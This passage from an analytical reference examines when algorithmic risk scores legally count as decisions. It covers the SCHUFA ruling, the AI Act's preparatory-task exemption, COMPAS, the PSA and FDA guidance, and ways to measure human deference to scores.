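The CJEU first held that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. It then found that the process was solely automated because a computer had produced the score, even though, as Noguera notes, a bank employee had made the final refusal. On the third condition, it found that the score affected people significantly, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

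Nathan Genicot remarks in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the CJEU seems to have swapped the first and third conditions. The dispute was about whether the score or the loan refusal was the decision, since nobody doubted that the refusal was significant. The CJEU resolved it with a fact about how banks behave, which it took from the German court without testing.

The CJEU also worried about a gap in legal protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision. OQ would have had no right to make SCHUFA explain the logic of the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything. The bank would have had to explain its own decision if Article 22 covered it, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

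This argument is strongest when one company scores and another decides. A bank that calculates its own scores can explain them, so there is less of a gap in legal protection. But the CJEU's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on who owns the software, so a bank would be unwise to assume that bringing its scoring in-house stops the scores from counting as decisions.

A raw score is a form of analysis, but it can count as a decision in law because of what other people do with it. Presumably, a tool that recommends "refuse" could also fall outside Article 22 if its users often ignore it and look carefully at other evidence.

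### What "almost all cases" can prove

A high refusal rate shows agreement, not deference. The table shows three imaginary banks, each with 1,000 applicants who score below its cutoff.

| Bank | Refused with the score | Would have refused without the score | Refusal rate | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 940 | 96% | 2 percentage points |
| B | 960 | 500 | 96% | 46 percentage points |
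| C | 600 | 100 | 60% | 50 percentage points |

Banks A and B have the same refusal rate, so a court that knows only that rate cannot tell them apart. However, at Bank A the score changes the result for 20 people. The bank would have refused nearly all the others without it, because they have low incomes or large debts. Bank C refuses far fewer than "almost all" of its low scorers, but the score changes more decisions there than at Bank A or Bank B.

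A regulator would learn more from a regression discontinuity analysis at the bank's cutoff than from the refusal rate alone, although the analysis could miss a gradual influence across the whole range of scores.

Deference may not be the right legal test, though. Suppose Bank A's staff refuse people on the score alone and never open their files. The results are nearly the same as a full review would produce, but no human has considered any of the applicants. The 20 people whom a full review would have approved are the ones who most need an explanation and a second look. A bank's process can therefore "draw strongly" on a score even if the score rarely changes the outcome.

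A refusal rate is also practical evidence, because a regulator can get it from the bank's records. Applicants can't prove what the bank would have done without the score, and the bank itself may not know. A regulator should probably treat a very high refusal rate as a reason to investigate, then check how long staff spend on each file, what else they read, and why they approved the few low scorers who got loans. If the regulator looked only at the rate, a bank could approve a handful of low scorers each month and say that refusal isn't automatic.

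After the judgment, SCHUFA said publicly that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive by itself. Customers have a reason to say that, because a decisive score would fall under the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

### When the scorer's duties depend on its customers

Genicot mainly objects that the same score could be a decision at one bank and not at another. If the first bank refuses everyone below 90% and the second treats the score as one factor among many, SCHUFA has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicant but not about the second's, although it did the same thing both times. SCHUFA also has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data for that purpose. At that point it may not know who will buy the score, since landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores.

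Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* draws the same conclusion for service providers generally. The law firm thinks a provider may fall outside Article 22 if its customer relies heavily on other factors. It hoped regulators would explain what "draws strongly" means in practice.

Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose to consumers their scores and the key factors that lowered them, however lenders use the scores. His approach would give everyone the same right to an explanation. But the Act only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 prohibits a decision unless an exception applies. Treating every score as a decision would therefore put a score that barely affects a loan under the same prohibition as one that settles it. A better reform would give people a right to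 an explanation of any score and keep the prohibition for scores that settle the outcome.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a scoring company can learn a lot about how its customers use its scores. It can ask them, write limits into its contracts and check a sample of decisions. When it doesn't know, it could assume that Article 22 applies, just as applicants for aviation approval must assume the higher level of automation when in doubt. This would be expensive, but the alternative is to put the burden on loan applicants, who know even less about how the bank used their score.

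### Later rulings and German reform

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a public employment service. The service's tool estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three bands, which affected the help they could get. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what advisers did, even if they had the formal right to make the final choice. The case suggests that "draws strongly" can also apply within a single organisation, with no separate company selling scores, and to a risk band as well as a percentage.

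The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The dispute was about how much the scoring company had to tell her.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to give that information to a regulator or court, which then weighs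 the company's interests against the applicant's. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse to give someone like OQ an explanation just by claiming a trade secret.

If the scoring company doesn't know the phone company's cutoff, it can tell the woman what would have raised her score, but not whether a higher score would have got her the contract. She may need information from both companies.

The SCHUFA case left German law in doubt. The Wiesbaden court pointed out that the scoring section of Germany's federal data protection act regulated only the use of scores, not their production. SCHUFA may need a law that authorises it to produce scores, because it has no contract with most of the people it scores. The CJEU added that such a law must include safeguards and comply with the rest of the GDPR.

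In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section to fill this gap. It would have allowed scoring under certain conditions and prohibited the use of people's names, addresses, social media data and bank transactions. The bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed and an early election followed in 2025. SCHUFA, meanwhile, announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which consumers could check themselves.

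### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI that count as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies that build or use systems for those purposes. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and prioritising emergency patients. It also includes some tools for courts and for predicting whether someone will reoffend.

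A system on the list can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The preamble explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. This is close to a test of deference. To qualify, the system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
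- It improves something that a human has already finished, for example by tidying the wording of a report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption for a "preparatory task" could be a large loophole, because almost any company could describe its score as preparation for somebody else's decision. The AI Act closes most of it by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Estimating someone's chance of default is profiling, so a credit scoring company can't use the exemption, no matter how little its customers rely on the score.

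| Tool at a lender | Does it profile the applicant? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts uploaded documents by type | No | Exempt |
| Translates a foreign payslip | No | Exempt |
| Gives an 86% chance of repayment | Yes | High-risk |
| Labels the applicant "medium risk" | Yes | High-risk |
| Recommends refusal | Yes | High-risk |

The last three rows show that the form of the output makes no difference here. The AI Act also avoids Genicot's problem, because the category depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, which the provider knows before selling the system. The disadvantage is that a score with almost no influence carries the same duties as one that settles every case.

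The AI Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that just follows rules written entirely by people. A checklist whose points a committee chose by hand could therefore fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if a computer added up the points and a lender drew strongly on the total.

Providers of high-risk systems have to design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use them have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would help with some of the problems in earlier sections, such as labels that readers interpret differently. But telling people about automation bias doesn't necessarily stop it, and the authority to override is of little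 use if overriding carries a penalty, as it does for a mortgage lender that loses its protection from liability.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. This right applies even if a human considered the case carefully, so it covers people whom Article 22 leaves out because their bank did not draw strongly enough on the score.

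### What had changed by December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. A separate omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | In force and unchanged |
| New wording for Article 22 | Proposed, with negotiations continuing |
| AI Act duties for credit scoring | Adopted, but apply from December 2, 2027 |
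| Exemption for preparatory tasks, and its limit for profiling | Not amended, and apply from the same date |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | The Commission has consulted on a draft |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted on July 8, delayed the duties for credit scoring and the other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It did not change the list or the content of the oversight duties. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic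 than real" and only provided more time.

The delay could affect scoring tools long after it ends, because private companies' systems already on the market on December 2, 2027 don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without the new duties. It is unclear whether retraining a model on recent data, as lenders need to do from time to time, would count as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

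The amendments also made it harder to check whether a company is using the exemption properly. A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system in a public EU database and name the condition it relies on, but it no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons. Journalists and applicants will therefore be able to see that a company considers its tool "preparatory" but not why. The provider must keep its own assessment, which regulators can request. The European Parliament and Council described the change as a way to cut costs without weakening protection.

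The omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support this understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need proper training once the rules for those systems apply.

The Commission's guidelines should help clarify which tasks count as preparatory. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a draft was open for comment until June 23, 2026. But guidelines can't change the AI Act, so even a broad reading of "preparatory" couldn't exempt a system that profiles people.

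The proposed GDPR changes would affect Article 22 more directly. The European Commission wants to rewrite it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't obviously change when a score counts as a decision, so the "draws strongly" test would probably still apply.

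The change may not happen. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed on its final negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

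### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. Most automated decisions are legal as long as the person affected can get information, make their case, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

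California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Technology "substantially replaces" human decisions when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

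An earlier draft went further. It also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That was close to the SCHUFA test, and the regulator dropped it. (The rules also matter less for lending than the list suggests, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.)

Suppose a recruiter rejects 96% of the applicants whom a bought-in tool scores below a cutoff, but she reads every CV, understands the score and is free to ignore it. California's rules for automated decisions probably wouldn't apply, because she is properly involved. In the UK, it would depend on how much her reading affected her decisions, and a rejection rate that high might raise doubts. In the EU, if she drew strongly on the score, the company that produced it might itself have made an automated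 decision, even though she made the final one. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, though Bristows notes that the British regulator has continued to refer to relevant EU cases.

An advantage of the British and Californian tests is that an employer can check its own procedures in advance. But a procedure can meet the tests' conditions for independent judgment without the reviewer actually judging independently. In the space-capsule experiments, students could have rejected a wrong diagnosis, but many accepted it.

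### A sentencing score in Wisconsin

The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, charges connected to a drive-by shooting. A report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS rating that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

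The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use the tool. They may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must also include a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that it predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals.

The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If he was right, he agreed with the score without deferring to it. But people are often wrong about what influences them, and a judge who has already seen a score can't go back and decide without it. Requiring judges to give independent reasons doesn't solve this problem, because a judge can usually find some in a long criminal record.

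The rule is also hard to follow literally. A score is useful at sentencing only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and when it tips a close case towards prison, it has determined the outcome. The court presumably meant that a score can't be the main reason for a sentence. That would still allow the score to have the most influence in close cases, where the judge's other reasons are evenly balanced and nobody reading the transcript could tell what made the difference.

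## Is "analysis only" an accurate label for a scoring tool?

Companies that sell risk scores often describe them as analysis and leave the decision to the customer. SCHUFA defended its credit scores this way. The company behind COMPAS also says that its software estimates the risk of reoffending and that the judge decides what to do about it. According to the COMPAS manual, users define what level of risk is too high.

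There is a good case for dividing the work like this. A private company has no authority to decide how many people a court should jail to prevent one crime. If the company only makes predictions, public officials have to make that value judgment, and voters can object to it.

The defence, though, claims both that the output doesn't choose an action and that a human really made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the first claim was true but the second was doubtful.

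### Does COMPAS favour jail?

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) argue that COMPAS contains a value judgment, because its predictions favour jail over release and nothing warns the judge of this. They used records from ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, on defendants in Broward County, including whether each person committed a new crime within two years. For every possible cutoff score, they counted the mistakes a judge would make by jailing everyone at or above it and releasing everyone else. The count covered 1,440 defendants, of whom 514 reoffended.

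| Rule | Jailed, but did not reoffend | Released, but reoffended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail at a score of 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Jail at a score of 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| The researchers' corrected version (average) | 165 | 313 | 478 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 514 | 514 |

The COMPAS cutoff with the fewest errors was 9, near the top of the scale. A judge who jailed people at lower scores would therefore make more mistakes overall, and most of the extra mistakes would be unnecessary jailings. (The study calls 4 "medium risk" and 7 "high risk", each one point below where the COMPAS band actually starts.)

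I think this finding is mostly about cutoffs, not the predictions. Even a tool with accurate probabilities leads to many unnecessary jailings if a judge uses a low cutoff. In the researchers' own simulations, a 50% cutoff produces as many unnecessary jailings as wrongful releases when risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When most people in the simulations have a low risk, a low cutoff produces far more unnecessary jailings than wrongful releases.

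In the main analysis, the researchers chose the cutoffs for jail. But the company chose where "medium" and "high" begin, and Engel and colleagues report that COMPAS suggests "(extended) supervision" for people in the high band, which is a recommendation. Their criticism is therefore much stronger against the bands than against the scores.

To correct the bias, they trained a neural network for each cutoff to predict when following that cutoff would be a mistake. Each network used the facts in ProPublica's data, except ethnicity, and was trained to minimize total errors. The corrected predictions were right about two-thirds of the time, almost regardless of the cutoff. Following them would have meant releasing 82% of the people who didn't reoffend, but also 61% of those who did.

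This replaces one value judgment with another, because minimising total errors treats both kinds as equally bad. Suppose a wrongful release is r times as bad as an unnecessary jailing. The corrected version then does less harm than a cutoff of 4 only if

165 + 313r < 577 + 73r,

which means r must be below about 1.7. A judge who thinks a wrongful release is twice as bad would do better with the cutoff of 4. She also couldn't express that view by choosing a lower cutoff in the corrected version, since every cutoff gives nearly the same result. Engel and colleagues don't claim that their version is morally better. They want legislatures or courts to set the trade-off openly, and they say a developer could adjust the correction to match.

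The study can't show that COMPAS made judges jail more people, because it assumes that judges follow a cutoff mechanically and doesn't examine their actual decisions. Bahl and colleagues examined decisions in Broward County and found that confinement fell after judges began to receive the scores. The two-year follow-up is also a poor match for bail decisions, which concern only the period before trial.

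### How the PSA's sponsors tried to separate scores from policy

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA in 2013. The first courts to use it also had a Decision Making Framework, which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. In 2018 the sponsors replaced this with the Release Conditions Matrix. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, written mainly for courts that had adopted the tool earlier, asks them to follow four rules:

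- Don't recommend detention. The matrix is for people whom a judge has already decided to release.
- Don't recommend money bail.
- Don't move people to a stricter level automatically because of their charge or any other fixed criterion.
- Avoid colours such as orange and red, which can alarm decision-makers needlessly.

The rule on money bail would have excluded Dane County's matrix.

APPR's *Promoting Success* stresses that the PSA itself makes no recommendation about release or detention. But APPR tells every jurisdiction that uses the PSA to write a matrix, so judges aren't meant to work from the score alone. The *PSA Scoring App* builds the local matrix into the software that calculates the scores. A judge who gets a score and the matrix's release level has received a recommendation, whoever wrote each part.

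Separating the prediction from the advice is still useful. A county can change its advice without changing the prediction, and residents who dislike the advice know whom to complain to. The separation also allows the tool to leave out advice on the most serious decision, whether to detain someone. According to APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework*, judges may consider PSA results in that decision, but the results shouldn't determine it. The format is therefore directive only when it recommends conditions of release, and is assistive for detention.

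Local documents can blur the distinction. The City of New Orleans' *PSA DMF* calls the levels in its matrix "Risk Levels", which sound like predictions although they reflect local policy. The sponsors' term, "release level", is more accurate. In an undated framework from Arizona Courts, certain charges, such as armed robbery, lead to the advice "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended" before anyone looks up the person's two main scores in the matrix. The charge therefore determines the recommended conditions, although the advice leaves open whether the person should be detained.

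Counties have a reason to add rules like this. Someone with no criminal record who faces a very serious violent charge can get a low PSA score, and few judges would ignore the charge. APPR's guide to the matrix acknowledges the problem and lets local teams add guidance for such cases, but allowing this is hard to reconcile with the guide's rule against automatic increases.

### How the FDA treats scores, recommendations and lists

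US medical regulators draw the line in a different place. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software isn't a medical device, and so escapes regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
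3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, interprets the condition on recommendations narrowly. Software doesn't meet the condition if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". It can meet the condition by giving a list of options, even a ranked one, but not by giving a single recommendation. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions.

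A bare risk score also fails, as the FDA's 2022 guidance stated explicitly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the new version drops that statement without saying that scores can pass. The new version lists some scores among the products for which the FDA will not enforce its device rules. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, marks one of them, a cardiovascular risk score, as meeting every condition except the one on recommendations. Such a score is therefore still legally a device, and the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules against it.

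| Output | Does it meet the condition on recommendations? | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Yes | Not a device, if it meets the other conditions |
| One recommended antibiotic | No | Rules not enforced, if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | No | Rules not enforced |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | No | Regulated |
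| Alarm for sepsis | No | Regulated |

The FDA exempts a ranked list of treatments but not a percentage, which is nearly the reverse of what the analysis–decision boundary would suggest. The agency seems to care more about how much choice the software leaves to the doctor. But a busy doctor could easily treat the first item on a ranked list as the recommendation.

The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to check the output, which is why it regulates the 24-hour score. It expects people to rely too much on automation when they have to act urgently, as the pilots in the icing experiment did. The guidance sets no minimum prediction period. One of its examples of software the FDA will leave alone predicts deaths within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the cutoff for scores may be somewhere between a day and three months.

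Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The phrase is especially hard to apply to a risk score, because a 12% chance of a heart attack isn't an option a doctor can choose.

Under the FDA's test, a developer can't escape regulation just by calling a score "analysis". Similarly, the EU's AI Act denies its exemption for preparatory tasks to any system that profiles people. But the FDA's test depends on what the software is for and how it works, and a developer doesn't have to measure how much doctors defer to the software.

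### Four questions to ask about the label

The following test is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard:

- Does the output name an action?
- Does the institution attach consequences to a band?
- Do decisions jump at the tool's cutoffs by more than the change in risk can explain?
- Do decisions change when the institution randomly withholds the output?

The label "analysis only" is wrong if the tool's output names an action, even if people usually ignore the advice. If only the institution attaches consequences to the output, the label may be accurate for the software as sold but not for the way people use it. A sharp change in decisions at a cutoff score suggests that the risk category, or a rule attached to it, is affecting those decisions.

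If withholding a scoring tool's output changes people's decisions, that refutes the claim that they would have made the same decisions anyway. It doesn't by itself make the label "analysis only" wrong. A thermometer reading of 39°C can change a doctor's decision without being a recommendation.

Suppose a company sells a bank a tool that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 for their risk of default and labels them low, medium or high risk. The company describes the tool as analysis only. Its output doesn't recommend an action, but the bank requires a senior manager to approve any loan to an applicant labeled high risk, which means a score of 60 or more.

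The bank approves 59% of applicants who score 59 and 42% of those who score 60. At other nearby scores, each extra point lowers the approval rate by about 1 percentage point, so about 16 of the 17 percentage points between the two groups need another explanation. The bank then hides the score and label in a random half of 10,000 applications and stops requiring the manager's approval for that half.

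| Band | Share of applicants | Approved with the output hidden | Approved with the output shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 82% | 88% |
| Medium | 30% | 66% | 66% |
| High | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| All applicants | 100% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

For every 100 applicants, showing the output adds 3 approvals in the low band (0.50 × 6) and removes 3 in the high band (0.20 × 15), so at least 6 get a different decision because of the tool and the rule attached to it. These changes cancel out in the bottom row, so a bank that looked only at that row would conclude that the tool had no effect.

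"Analysis only" accurately describes the product the company sold, but not how the bank uses it. A better description would be "estimates the risk of default; this bank requires a manager's approval at 60 or above". To find out how much of the effect comes from that requirement, the bank could keep labeling applicants as high-risk but waive the manager's approval for a random half of them.

The company can check before the sale whether the tool's output names an action. The other three questions depend on what the customer does, so the company can't honestly promise that the tool will remain "analysis only" after the sale.

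### Why one early test isn't enough

The bank's results could change as its loan officers get used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. They distinguish between:

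- the immediate effect, which is what happens the first time someone gets the algorithm's help
- the habituation effect, which is the further change from having had that help many times before
- the skilling effect, which is how differently people perform after losing the algorithm than if they had never had it.

Wang and Baiocchi define these effects by the quality of the results, but the same distinctions apply to deference. They show that randomising each decision, as the bank did, can give the wrong answer. Officers in such a test see the output in only half their cases, so they get less used to it than they would in practice.

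Suppose seeing the output raises agreement with it by 5 percentage points at first, and by up to 10 more as officers get used to it. In a simple version of Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long test that showed officers the output half the time would measure an effect of 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. Once officers were used to seeing it every time, the effect would be 5 + 10 = 15 points. If officers instead learned to ignore the tool because of its mistakes, the test would overstate its lasting influence.

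The cases without the output also become a less reliable comparison over time. Officers may learn to guess the scores, as the credit committees in Colombia seem to have done, or lose some of their own skill. A small difference between the two groups of cases could then mean that the tool has changed how officers decide even when they can't see it.

The Dane County trial may have had the same problem. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis found no evidence that getting the printout in one case affected later ones, but that its test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

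The proposed solution is to randomise decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. In simulations where users became steadily more reliant on the algorithm, this design estimated the algorithm's average effect better than randomising each decision only if there were enough decision-makers. It needed about 175 or more when habituation was strong and about 3,700 or more when it was weak. These results are theoretical, so they show how an early test can mislead but not how often it does.

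Few banks have that many loan officers in one place. A smaller bank could still have a few randomly chosen officers work without the tool from the start, and compare their decisions with their colleagues' after a month, six months and a year. The estimates would be rough, but they could reveal a large change that a single test in the first month would miss.
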